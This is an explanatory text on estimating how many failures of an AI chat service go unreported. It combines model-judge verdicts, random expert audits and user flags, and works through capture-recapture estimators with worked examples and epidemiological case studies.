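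That condition can fail when the model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested two small models on biology questions, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. That judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and only 1.09 for the other's. A sum of 1 means the verdicts are no better than chance. Applying one model's correction to both produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A company therefore needs new expert verdicts for each new model, which reduces the expert work it saves by using a judge.

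### A judge that shares the model's mistakes

The cheapest judge of a company's chatbot is often the chatbot's own model with different instructions. If that model learned an outdated drug guideline, it will give outdated advice as the chatbot and approve the same advice as the judge.

Suppose such shared mistakes cause the judge in the example to catch only 30% of the failures, with the same 30,000 false alarms as before. Experts who read only the marked transcripts would then miss 70% of the failures. The corrected estimate would still be unbiased, because the experts' random sample includes failures that the judge missed. But the judge would add almost no precision, since 2,000 expert verdicts with its help would give an estimate only about as precise as 2,170 expert verdicts without it.

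Shared mistakes are also hard to detect if the reference verdicts come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used a single model family for both its coding agents and its judges, and acknowledges that it cannot distinguish the faults of model judges in general from those specific to that family. Human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on those 15 labelled the other 39. The agreement figures therefore mostly measure how well a judge agreed with another model.

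A judge from a different company may have different blind spots, but it can also share them, since many models learn from similar text. Bentley and colleagues had four judges from three model families grade the simulated suicide-risk conversations on the same detailed form as the clinicians. The results were encouraging and stable across judges, and the judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. That is higher than the clinicians' 0.77 agreement with each other, but a consensus of three people is steadier than one person's grades, so the difference doesn't show that the judge was better than a clinician.

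A judge helps more if it is stronger than the model it grades. A company can use its largest model to grade a small, cheap one, or give the judge more time and tools so that it can look up a citation the chatbot wrote from memory. For its best model, the company may have no stronger judge, and a weaker judge can give a better model a lower score. Dorner and colleagues describe a judge that uses its own answers to yes-or-no questions as the answer key. If a model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong, it loses marks for each of those additional right answers. When they graded ten leading models using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the models were ranked badly out of order.

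Newer judges aren't always better. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 predicted people's votes better than the older GPT-4o-mini in one comparison, equally well in another and worse in the third, although the samples were small. A company can test a new judge at little cost by running it on transcripts that experts have already graded. The experts' verdicts remain valid, so the company only has to recalculate the correction.

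## Estimating the unreported failures from a random audit and user flags

In the invented month, users flagged 10,000 conversations, and experts found 100 failures in a random sample of 2,000. Users had flagged 12 of those 100. The company can use these numbers to estimate how many failures users did not report, using a method biologists developed to count wild animals.

Suppose a biologist nets 200 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 150 fish, and 15 of them have her mark, so she has caught 7.5% of the marked fish again. If unmarked fish are just as easy to catch, her second catch also contained 7.5% of all the fish, so the pond holds 150 / 0.075 = 2,000 fish.

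In symbols, n₁ is the number of fish she marked, n₂ the size of her second catch, m the number of marked fish in it, and N the number of fish in the pond. She assumes that

m / n₁ = n₂ / N

and therefore estimates

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the *Lincoln–Petersen estimator*, a form of *capture-recapture*, which estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two or more incomplete lists of its members.

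For a chat service, the first list is the failures that users flagged and the second is the failures that the audit found. Suppose for now that experts have read all 10,000 flagged conversations and confirmed 6,000 of them as failures. The random audit found 12 of those 6,000, or 0.2%. If it found the same share of all failures, the month had

6,000 × 100 / 12 = 50,000 failures

and users left 44,000 of them unreported.

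### An estimate that rests on 12 matches

By chance, the audit could easily have included 8 or 16 of the flagged failures instead of 12. If it still found 88 unflagged ones, the estimate would change a lot:

| Matches | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72,000 | 64,700 |
| 12 | 50,000 | 46,600 |
| 16 | 39,000 | 37,100 |

Four matches too few raise the Lincoln–Petersen estimate by 22,000, while four too many lower it by only 11,000. The estimator is therefore too high on average when there are few matches, and with no matches at all it would divide by zero. The *Chapman estimator* corrects for this by adding 1 to each count:

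N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For 12 matches, the Chapman estimator gives about 46,600, which is below 50,000. But its estimates for 8 and 16 matches average about 50,900, compared with 55,500 for Lincoln–Petersen.

The Chapman estimator is too low on average when the expected number of matches is very small. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, simulated a community with 50 cases of a disease and two lists expected to share about two of them. The Chapman estimates averaged 46 cases.

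Neither formula removes the uncertainty from having few matches. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* used three sources of patients with little overlap, and suggests that the small overlap may explain its wide confidence interval.

### What the calculation assumes

The two formulas give sensible estimates only under certain conditions. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which matched voluntary reports of drug harm with a French hospital's records, lists six conditions, four of which matter most here.

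The population has to be closed, meaning that no failures enter or leave it between the two lists. A chat service can come close to this by fixing the month in advance, but users can still delete conversations. If they delete a tenth of the flagged ones after the company has counted them, the audit finds fewer flagged failures and the estimate is almost 10% too high.

The company must also match the lists correctly. Suppose a user flags a conversation for its rude tone, and an expert finds a wrong dose in it. This is a match if the company counts conversations, but not if it counts individual failures. Emailed complaints may be impossible to match with any conversation.

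Both lists should contain only real failures. A company that treated all 10,000 flags as failures would calculate 10,000 × 100 / 12, or about 83,000, which is two-thirds too high. A larger audit doesn't correct this error. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simulated 1,000 people, 100 of whom had a disease, and a first list in which 72% of entries were real cases. The uncorrected Chapman estimate averaged between 132 and 140. With a random sample of 50 people, 79% of its 95% intervals contained the true number. With a sample of 500, only 3% did, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong number.

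Finally, the lists must be independent, which means that being on one list doesn't change a failure's chance of being on the other. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied the Chapman estimator to two automated searches of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search found 49 relevant markets, a search by meaning found 56, and 30 were on both lists. The estimated total is about 91, but the paper warns that the estimate will be too low if the two searches tend to find the same markets, and it doesn't treat 91 as a count of the whole population.

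### Independence from a random draw

Independence is usually the hardest condition to meet, because cases that are easy to find by one method are often easy to find by another. In an *anchor design*, one of the two lists comes from a random sample. Lyles and colleagues recommended this design for disease testing, and the company's audit uses it too.

The company picked its 2,000 transcripts with random numbers, which have nothing to do with what users thought of the answers. Each failure therefore had the same 0.2% chance of entering the audit, whether or not a user had flagged it. The flags don't have to be representative of anything. Users may flag mostly broken code, or only failures that annoy them, and the chance of 0.2% stays the same. (The draw only decides which transcripts experts read, so experts who miss the same subtle failures as users would still make the lists dependent.)

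The standard formulas also require every member of the population to have an equal chance of being on a list, according to *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in Gaza. Only one list has to meet this condition. A simple random sample does so by design, so it can be paired with user flags, which could never meet it.

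A random draw has another advantage. Lincoln–Petersen has to work out the audit's catch rate from the 12 matches, but the company chose that rate itself and knows that it is exactly 0.002. It can therefore leave the matches out of the calculation. If experts have confirmed 6,000 flagged failures, the company only needs to estimate the hidden ones. The audit found 88 of these, and each of them stands for 1 / 0.002 = 500:

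6,000 + 88 / 0.002 = 50,000

With 8 or 16 matches instead of 12, this estimate would still be 50,000.

### When some of the flags are wrong

Few companies would pay experts to read all 10,000 flagged conversations. Ge and colleagues showed that they don't have to, because the random sample also contains some flagged conversations and can be used to estimate flag precision:

failures = flag precision × number of flags + unflagged failures found / ψ

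The company's experts confirmed 12 of the 20 flagged transcripts in their sample, so its flag precision is about 0.6:

0.6 × 10,000 + 88 / 0.002 = 6,000 + 44,000 = 50,000

The first term is the number of failures users flagged, and the second is the number of hidden failures. Dividing 6,000 by 50,000 gives a reporting fraction of 12%.

A real sample would seldom contain exactly 20 flagged transcripts, so the company should use the actual sampling rate among the unflagged ones. If it drew 30 flagged transcripts and 1,970 unflagged ones, ψ would be 1,970 / 990,000, or 0.00199.

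The company only needs a record of the flags. A user who checked an answer and thought it was fine usually leaves no record, just like a user who never checked. If the answer was wrong, both cases belong in the unflagged group, and the audit estimates the number of such failures without separating them. The company doesn't need a record of thumbs-ups either, because those conversations can count as unflagged. Doerfler and colleagues consider having a record of only the positives the most common situation in disease monitoring, where the first list often contains only positive tests.

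Justified complaints that the company can't link to a conversation can be counted twice. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 flags came by email without enough detail to find the conversation, and 60% of them were justified. Those 1,200 failures would be in the first term of the formula and also in the second, because the audit would treat them as unflagged. The estimated total would then be 1,200 too high. If the company leaves the 2,000 emails out of its count of flags, the total is right, but the reporting fraction is too low because some of the failures counted as unreported did lead to a complaint.

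### How much precision the flags add

The company could also have ignored the flags and divided its 100 failures by 0.002, which gives the same 50,000. The methods differ in their standard errors:

| Method | Estimated failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln–Petersen, with all flags read | 50,000 | 13,500 |
| Chapman, with all flags read | 46,600 | 11,600 |
| Audit alone | 50,000 | 4,870 |
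| Audit and flags, with precision estimated from 20 flagged transcripts | 50,000 | 4,710 |
| Audit and flags, with all flags read | 50,000 | 4,600 |

The two classical formulas give much worse estimates than the random audit alone, because they don't use the known sampling rate. Doerfler and colleagues found the same ranking in a simulation of 10,000 people with 500 cases, where the random sample included a tenth of the people. The standard deviation was 89 for the Chapman estimates, 65 for estimates from the random sample alone, and 52 for estimates from the anchor design.

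Adding the flags lowers the standard error of the audit by only 3%. To see where the 4,710 comes from, take the two terms of the formula separately. The standard error of the flagged failures is

10,000 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 1,100

and that of the hidden failures is

990,000 × √(0.0444 × 0.9556 / 1,980) ≈ 4,600

where 0.0444 is the failure rate in the unflagged sample, 88 / 1,980. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 4,710. Nearly all of it comes from the hidden failures, and reading more complaints does nothing to reduce that part. Having experts read the other 9,980 flagged conversations would take about 1,660 hours at ten minutes each, and would only lower the standard error to 4,600.

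Flags can add much more if users report most failures. This table assumes that all flags are justified and that the month still has 50,000 failures:

| Reporting fraction | Standard error with 2,000 audits | Audits needed for the same precision without flags |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4,600 | 2,300 |
| 50% | 3,500 | 3,900 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 7,700 |
| 90% | 1,600 | 19,000 |

A general chat service is unlikely to get near the bottom of this table if users rate only about 2% of conversations. A coding tool that makes reporting easy might do better for one kind of failure, such as code that doesn't run.

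The flags also have to be reliable. In one of Ge and colleagues' simulations, the first list included about 40% of the real cases, but only a third of its entries were real. Using the list reduced the standard deviation only slightly, from 28.4 to 28.1.

The company can also pool several lists, for example by counting a conversation as flagged if either a user or a model judge marked it. The lists must be independent of the random sample, but they can depend on each other. With the model judge from the earlier example, which marked 70,000 conversations and caught 80% of the failures, the formula gives 40,000 + 20 / 0.002 = 50,000 failures. The standard error is about 3,700, the same as for the best-weighted correction of the judge's rate, because the two calculations are equivalent. User flags alone work like a judge that marks very few conversations and misses 88% of the failures.

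Flags are more useful for estimating the reporting fraction. From the 100 failures in the sample alone, 12 of which were flagged, the company would estimate 12% plus or minus about 6 percentage points. Using the known total of 10,000 flags reduces the margin to about 4 points. If experts read 370 flagged conversations in all instead of 20, it falls to about 2 points. So a company that mainly wants to know its failure rate should spend its money on random transcripts, but one that wants to know what share of failures users flag should also pay experts to read some flagged conversations.

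To save money in April, the company could divide that month's justified flags by 0.12, the reporting fraction it measured in March. This works only if the fraction hasn't changed, which a chat service can't count on. If it fell to 8%, the April estimate would be a third too low. *An option for measuring maternal mortality in developing countries* used a similar method across places. Some villages had two networks of local informants who reported deaths, so the researchers could estimate what share one of the networks found. They then used that share to estimate total deaths in villages that had only that network, which works if the network is equally thorough everywhere.

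### Cancer recurrences in Georgia

Ge and colleagues developed their formula for a register of cancer patients. Hospitals in the US state of Georgia report when a patient's cancer has returned, but they miss some cases and report others wrongly. The researchers studied 1,029 people diagnosed with breast cancer between 2013 and 2015 and treated at five hospitals in the Atlanta area. On 1 May 2022 they drew a random sample of 200, and trained reviewers read those patients' medical records.

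| | Reviewers found a recurrence | Reviewers found none | Not reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital reported a recurrence | 14 | 3 | 66 | 83 |
| No report | 17 | 166 | 763 | 946 |
| Total | 31 | 169 | 829 | 1,029 |

The hospital reports correspond to user flags and the reviewers to the experts. The reviewers confirmed 14 of 17 reports, a precision of 82%. They had read the records of 183 of the 946 patients without a report, so ψ was 0.193:

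0.82 × 83 + 17 / 0.193 ≈ 156 recurrences

The 95% interval runs from about 119 to 199. By this estimate, the hospitals had reported about 68 of the 156 recurrences, or 44%.

The random sample alone gives an estimate of 159.5 recurrences, with a standard error of 23.7. Adding the hospital reports lowers the standard error by 13%, to 20.7. This reduction is larger than in the invented month, mostly because the hospitals reported a much larger share of the cases. The Chapman estimator without a correction for false reports gives 178 recurrences, with a standard error of 29.6.

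Doerfler and colleagues reanalysed the same patients using only the reports that reviewers had checked. Reviewers had checked 73 of the 83 reports and confirmed 67. The new estimate was 161.5, with a slightly narrower interval than before, from 130 to 204. Leaving out the ten unchecked reports was not a problem because the method accepts any list of real cases, even an incomplete one.

Both analyses treat the review of the random sample as correct. But 15 of the confirmed reports concerned patients who were also in that sample, and in the sample review, the reviewers found no recurrence in three of these patients, although both reviews followed the same protocol. The researchers counted the three as non-cases. The registry can't be used to test the method because nobody knows the true number of recurrences among the 1,029 patients. The evidence that the method works comes from the simulations,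 where the researchers set the true number.

Those simulations also show that small audits need a better interval than the usual plus or minus two standard errors. When Ge and colleagues sampled 50 of 1,000 people, the usual 95% interval for their estimator contained the true number only 88% of the time, while a Bayesian interval contained it 95% of the time.

### Complaints and incident reports in hospitals

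Patients' complaints resemble user flags more than hospital reports of recurrences do. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared complaints and other reports with what experts found in the records of 14 Dutch hospitals. The experts looked for adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care that led to disability, death or a longer hospital stay.

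Nurses screened 5,375 records from 2004 for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating room, and physicians reviewed the records that had any. They found 498 adverse events. Only 18 of these, or 3.6%, also appeared in informal complaints, formal complaints, legal claims or the incident reports that staff file.

In the sample, 62 patients had both an adverse event and a report, and those patients had 70 adverse events between them. Counting all 70 as reported would have given a reporting fraction of 14%. But when a researcher compared the descriptions, most of the reports were about something other than the adverse event. For example, a family might have complained about how a doctor spoke to them when the adverse event was a wrong dose.

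Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues made no capture-recapture estimate. They didn't need one for the reporting fraction, because the overlap in a random sample estimates it directly, as 12 out of 100 did in the invented month. However, they sampled 200 discharged patients from each hospital and up to 200 who had died, rather than drawing a simple random sample, so without weighting, the 3.6% doesn't describe ordinary admissions. It is also somewhat too low because they counted only reports filed in 2004, and complaints and legal claims often come later.

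Of the 348 patients in the sample with any report, only 16 had one that matched an adverse event, a precision of 4.6%. Many of the other reports may have been justified, since staff also report near misses and patients complain about poor communication, but they would have added almost nothing to an estimate of the number of adverse events.

Other hospitals have had similar results. *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting* (Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies that used the Global Trigger Tool, a procedure in which reviewers screen records for warning signs and then read the suspicious ones closely. Across 14 studies with 7,166 adverse events, voluntary incident reports caught a median of 3.9% of the events that the tool found. The average was 7.0%, but it falls to 4.7% without one study of psychiatric patients, in which incident reports caught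 37.4%. An earlier review by members of the team covered eight studies and found an average of 4%.

The hospital reporting rate of about 4% may not apply to chatbot users. Hospital staff file most incident reports, and they may fear blame for an event they were involved in, while a chatbot user has no such reason to keep quiet. But staff are also trained to recognise harm and often have a duty to report it.

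The 4% is also a share of the events that reviewers found, and reviewers miss some. In the three of the 14 studies that checked for this, reviewers had missed 2 of 4, 2 of 11 and 19 of 21 of the events that staff had reported. If an audit misses failures in this way, its estimate of the hidden ones is too low. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the anchor design to cases where the tests on both lists make mistakes, provided their sensitivity and specificity are known.

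### No complete study of an AI assistant yet

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have had experts grade a random sample of real conversations with an AI assistant, matched their verdicts with user flags, and estimated how many failures both the experts and the users missed. Several studies have done some of these steps.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 comments on research papers. Users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them (2.5%), disliking 283. The researchers examined the disliked comments and found that most were unhelpful, which is evidence about the precision of user flags. To estimate how many unhelpful comments users did not flag, the researchers would also have needed to grade a random sample of the 27,304 comments that received no dislike.

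Potts and Sudhof drew a random sample of real conversations, but a model graded it and they had no record of button presses. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) studies failures that users of a deployed on-device model could not detect from any visible cue. It uses a model judge to check whether the model's summaries were faithful to their sources, and leaves human grading for future work. It also has no user flags to compare with the judge's verdicts.

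The study of the mental-health chatbot Ash probably came closest to matching expert verdicts with user feedback. Clinicians graded 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts, and the company received feedback from users. But the clinicians found no failures in that sample, so there was nothing to match with the feedback. In Nairobi, the expert verdicts and the clinicians' ratings concerned different versions of the tool. If researchers had expert verdicts and user ratings for the same responses, they could calculate the reporting fraction, which is the share of harmful responses that received a thumbs-down.

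## When both methods miss the same failures

A company without a random audit may still have two lists of failures, one from user flags and one from an automated monitor, such as a model judge that reads every conversation. It could have experts confirm the entries on both lists and then apply the Lincoln–Petersen formula. But neither list is a random sample, so the two may not be independent.

*List dependence* is the tendency of two detection methods to catch, or to miss, the same failures. Suppose some fish in the biologist's pond feed near the surface, and she casts her net there both times. Her second catch will contain many marked fish, so she will think she has marked a large share of all the fish in the pond rather than just those near the surface. Positive dependence of this kind makes the estimated total too low.

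### How lists become dependent

One list can influence the other directly. If the app shows a warning whenever the monitor marks an answer, the warning may prompt users to complain. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a similar problem in studies that matched France's hospital database with registers of infectious disease. The review says researchers should strongly suspect positive dependence because the doctors who code a diagnosis for the database are often also responsible for notifying the register.

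The dependence can also be negative when one method directly affects what the other catches. If the monitor blocks a bad answer before the user sees it, the user can't flag it. The two lists then share fewer failures than they would if the methods were independent, so the estimate is too high.

Lists can also be dependent without influencing each other, because some failures are easier for any method to catch. Statisticians call this *unequal catchability*. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cancer registry that uses death certificates and hospital discharge records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. According to *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, milder whooping cough cases in older patients are less likely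 to be tested, to test positive and to be reported to the authorities.

A company can prevent some direct influence, for example by hiding the monitor's verdicts from users. Unequal catchability is harder to remove because it comes from the failures themselves.

### A second invented month

In this example, a month again has 50,000 failures, of which 10,000 are obvious and 40,000 are persuasive. Users and the monitor are each more likely to catch an obvious failure than a persuasive one, but within each type, whether users catch a failure is independent of whether the monitor does.

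| | Obvious | Persuasive | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Users flagged | 5,000 (50%) | 1,000 (2.5%) | 6,000 |
| The monitor caught | 8,000 (80%) | 4,000 (10%) | 12,000 |
| On both lists | 4,000 | 100 | 4,100 |
| On neither list | 1,000 | 35,100 | 36,100 |

The company knows only that its lists contain 6,000 and 12,000 failures, with 4,100 in common. Lincoln–Petersen gives

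6,000 × 12,000 / 4,100 ≈ 17,600 failures

The lists contain 13,900 different failures, so the company would conclude that users and the monitor both missed about 3,700. They really missed 36,100.

The monitor caught 4,100 of the 6,000 flagged failures, or 68%, and the formula assumes that it caught 68% of the others too. But most of the flagged failures were obvious ones, which the monitor is good at catching, and it caught only 24% of all failures.

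The usual margin of error does not show whether both methods tend to miss the same failures. Because the overlap is large, the company would report 17,600 failures, plus or minus about 250. That margin covers only chance variation in the overlap and assumes that the lists are independent.

The size of the error depends on how closely the two catch rates vary together. Let p be the chance that users flag a particular failure and q the chance that the monitor catches it. If the two catches are independent for each individual failure, the share of failures on both lists is the average of p × q, which equals

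average p × average q + covariance of p and q

The formula assumes that the covariance is zero. Here the averages are 0.12 and 0.24, so the lists would share 2.9% of failures if they were independent. They share 8.2%, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 2.85.

Dependence between the lists distorts the estimate more when the lists are short. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015), in *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, simulated a population of 1,000 with dependent lists. When each list caught half the population and they shared 400 people, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate averaged 625. When the lists caught 30% and 10% and shared 65 people, it averaged only 464, although the dependence was weaker. The two lists together found 600 people in the first simulation but only 335 in the second, so the second estimate depended more on the assumption about the people neither list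 had found.

### Why two lists cannot reveal their own dependence

The *odds ratio* measures how strongly two lists depend on each other, and it equals 1 when they are independent. Among the 6,000 flagged failures, the monitor caught 4,100 and missed 1,900, so the odds of a catch were 4,100 / 1,900, or about 2.16. Among the 44,000 unflagged failures, it caught 7,900 and missed 36,100, so the odds were about 0.22. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 9.9.

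Rearranging the definition gives the number of failures that both methods missed:

missed by both = odds ratio × (flagged only × caught by the monitor only) / on both lists

With the company's counts, the part after the odds ratio is 1,900 × 7,900 / 4,100, or about 3,700. That is also the Lincoln–Petersen answer, because the formula assumes an odds ratio of 1. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the company repeats the calculation with other values:

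| Assumed odds ratio | Missed by both | All failures | Share users flagged | Share the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 | 17,600 | 34% | 68% |
| 3 | 11,000 | 24,900 | 24% | 48% |
| 10 | 36,600 | 50,500 | 12% | 24% |

Every row fits the company's data perfectly because the company has only three counts (flagged only, caught only and both) from which to estimate four unknowns: the total, the two catch rates and the odds ratio. To calculate the odds ratio, it would need to know how many failures are on neither list, which is the number it wants to estimate. Collecting the same two lists for another year would make the three counts more precise but would not show how many failures both methods missed.

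Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that the same problem exists with any number of lists. The researcher always has to assume something about how the cases found relate to the cases missed, and cannot test that assumption with the data. They recommend giving no estimate if the researcher can't justify one from knowledge of how the lists came about.

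Sun and colleagues propose a less drastic solution, which is to assume only a range for the odds ratio and report the corresponding range of totals. If the company is sure that the odds ratio is between 1 and 10, it can report between 17,600 and 50,500 failures, before allowing for chance. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, but the result is only as reliable as the reasons for the assumed limits on the odds ratio. A company that thought an odds ratio above 3 was implausible would report at most 24,900 failures.

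### Separating the failures by type

If the lists are dependent because some failures are easier to catch, the company can try to separate the easy ones from the difficult ones. Applying Lincoln–Petersen to each type in the example gives the right answer:

obvious: 5,000 × 8,000 / 4,000 = 10,000

persuasive: 1,000 × 4,000 / 100 = 40,000

This requires independence only within each group. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives the example of two regions of equal population. One list mostly includes people from the first region, and the other mostly includes people from the second. Few people would be on both lists, so an estimate for the whole population would be too high, but separate estimates for the two regions could both be right.

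In practice, the company would have to guess which features of a conversation make a failure easy to catch, and it might group failures by subject. Suppose 8,000 of the 16,000 failures in conversations about code are obvious, and 2,000 of the 34,000 in other conversations. The company would estimate about 9,400 failures in the first group and 9,800 in the second, for a total of 19,200. That is hardly better than the 17,600 from a single calculation, because both groups still mix obvious and persuasive failures.

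The company also can't define the groups by what its users did. If it called a failure obvious whenever a user had flagged it, the persuasive group would contain no flagged failures, and the formula would have no overlap to use.

### Adding a third list

*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two common approaches to dependent lists. One is to measure every relevant feature and assume independence among cases that share those features. The other is to collect more lists and fit a *log-linear model*, in which the logarithm of each expected count is a sum of terms.

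With three lists, there are eight combinations, from "on all three" to "on none", and the company can count all but the last. The full model has eight terms: a baseline, one for each list, one for each pair of lists and one for all three together. Seven counts can't determine eight terms, so researchers usually set the three-way term to zero. The model then allows each pair of lists to be dependent, but it assumes that the odds ratio between any two lists is the same whether or not a failure is on the third.

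To see how well this works, suppose the company adds a second monitor, which catches 60% of obvious failures and 5% of persuasive ones, again independently within each type. Write n₁₁₀ for the number of failures on the first two lists but not the third, and so on. The estimate is

n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

= (2,405 × 1,255 × 5,305 × 2,355) / (1,695 × 645 × 2,595) ≈ 13,300

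All three methods actually missed about 33,700 failures. The third list improved the estimate, but the estimate still leaves out most of these failures. Among the failures that the second monitor caught, the odds ratio between user flags and the first monitor is 3.4. The model assumes the same ratio among the failures that the second monitor missed, but the true ratio there is 8.6. The model reproduces all seven counts exactly, so the company could not detect this mistake by checking the model's fit.

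Researchers often remove more terms, for example by assuming that two of the lists are independent once the others are taken into account. This can make the estimate more precise, but Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues point out that if the assumption is wrong, it can bias the estimate by any amount.

Another option is a *latent class model*, which assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups and that the lists are independent within each. That describes the invented month exactly, with obvious and persuasive failures as the two groups. But a real company wouldn't know how many groups there were. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues also show that the counts can determine a two-group model only if there are at least four lists, and a three-group model only if there are at least six.

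They also show with real data how much the estimate can depend on the assumption. Three organisations had interviewed refugees about civilian deaths in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999, and a fourth list came from exhumation reports. Together the lists contained 4,400 deaths. The researchers estimated a total of 9,691 deaths (95% interval 8,074 to 11,308) when they assumed that the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists were independent, and 16,941 (5,304 to 28,579) when they made the usual log-linear assumption that there is no four-way term.

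They prefer the lower estimate because they can defend its assumption. The two organisations had worked in similar areas, and neither had tried to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to another project. With four lists, the log-linear assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and whether that assumption is plausible is hard to say.

Even the assumption they prefer could be somewhat wrong. Human Rights Watch chose where to interview partly based on reports of abuses, so deaths on its list may have been more likely to be on the other list too. An odds ratio of about 1.4 between the two lists would raise the estimate to 12,942, and one of about 2 would raise it to the log-linear figure.

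### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a formula that makes unequal catchability part of the calculation. For M lists, Böhning and van der Heijden give the number of missed cases as at least

(M − 1) / M × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of cases on exactly one list and f₂ the number on exactly two. In the invented month, 1,900 + 7,900 = 9,800 failures are on one list and 4,100 are on both, so

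missed by both ≥ 9,800² / (4 × 4,100) ≈ 5,900

To see where this comes from, suppose each failure has its own chance p of being on a list, and that this chance is the same for both lists. Adding over all the failures, we expect

- f₂ = sum of p²
- f₁ = 2 × sum of p(1 − p)
- f₀ = sum of (1 − p)², the number missed by both

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of p(1 − p) can't be larger than the sum of p² times the sum of (1 − p)². Therefore (f₁ / 2)² ≤ f₂ × f₀, and dividing by f₂ gives the bound. The two sides are equal only if every failure has the same p. The more p varies between failures, the further the bound can fall below the true number.

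In the example, the estimate is far too low, at 5,900 compared with 36,100. Using more lists can reduce this error. In a simulation of 200 people, half of whom were six times as likely to be registered as the rest, Böhning and van der Heijden found that the estimated total was 54 too low with five rounds of registration and 34 too low with ten.

The bound also assumes that each failure is equally likely to be on either list, which is rarely true of user flags and a monitor. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals*, a study of salmonella reporting in Greece, used Chao's formula beside Chapman's because dependence affects it less. But with two lists, part of that advantage is an accident of the arithmetic. Chao's estimate exceeds the Lincoln–Petersen one by

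(caught by the monitor only − flagged only)² / (4 × on both lists)

which is 2,200 in the invented month. The formula adds this amount because the monitor's list is longer than the users' list, whether or not the lists are dependent.

*Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* (Durusoy and Karababa, 2010) applied both formulas to two lists of cases, one from laboratory results and one from doctors' notifications. For hepatitis A, the lists were similar in length (560 and 587 cases), and the estimates were almost identical (1,852 with Chapman and 1,858 with Chao). For hepatitis C, the lists had 1,757 and 89 cases, and the estimates were 2,081 with Chapman and 11,359 with Chao. Chao's estimate can't be taken as a safe minimum when the lists are so unequal.

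The problem is clearest when the lists are independent. If users flagged 12% of the 50,000 failures and the monitor independently caught 24%, together they would miss about 33,400. Chao's formula would estimate about 39,700 missed failures, so its supposed lower bound would be above the true number.

### Measuring the dependence with a small audit

The company can estimate the number of failures on neither list directly from a random sample. Suppose it draws 500 of its 1,000,000 conversations, so ψ is 0.0005, and experts find 18 failures on neither list. If the lists were independent, 3,700 failures would be on neither, and the sample should contain only about two of them. Finding 18 by chance would be practically impossible, so the company would know its lists were strongly dependent.

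It could also estimate the odds ratio. Each of the 18 failures represents 2,000, so an estimated 36,000 failures were missed and the odds ratio is 36,000 / 3,700, or almost 10. The 95% interval is wide, from about 6 to 16, but the 500 transcripts are enough to rule out both independence and an odds ratio of 3. The two lists alone could not rule out either, however much data they contained.

Once the company has the sample, it doesn't need the odds ratio to estimate its failures. It can merge the lists, as Ge and colleagues propose, and add the estimated number of failures on neither:

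13,900 + 18 / 0.0005 = 49,900

The company can't reliably save money by measuring the odds ratio once and reusing it in later months, because the odds ratio depends on the mix of failures as well as on the two methods. Suppose training removes four-fifths of the obvious failures and nothing else changes. Users and the monitor now both miss 35,300 failures, and the odds ratio falls to about 6. If the company used the old odds ratio, it would estimate 56,600 and think hidden failures had increased a lot, when they had decreased slightly.

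### Kidney injuries in a French hospital

Many medical studies have only two lists and no random sample. Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, of drug-induced kidney injuries, studied patients at Amiens University Hospital in the first half of 2019. The researchers used the hospital's discharge data to find patients with acute kidney injury, and a pharmacologist read their records to decide whether a drug had contributed. This review identified 445 cases. Health workers had reported 36 cases to the national database of drug side effects, although French law requires them to report such reactions, and 27 of those were also among the 445. Lincoln–Petersen gives

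445 × 36 / 27 ≈ 593 cases

By this estimate, the review had found 75% of the cases and the reports 6.1%, while 139 cases were on neither list.

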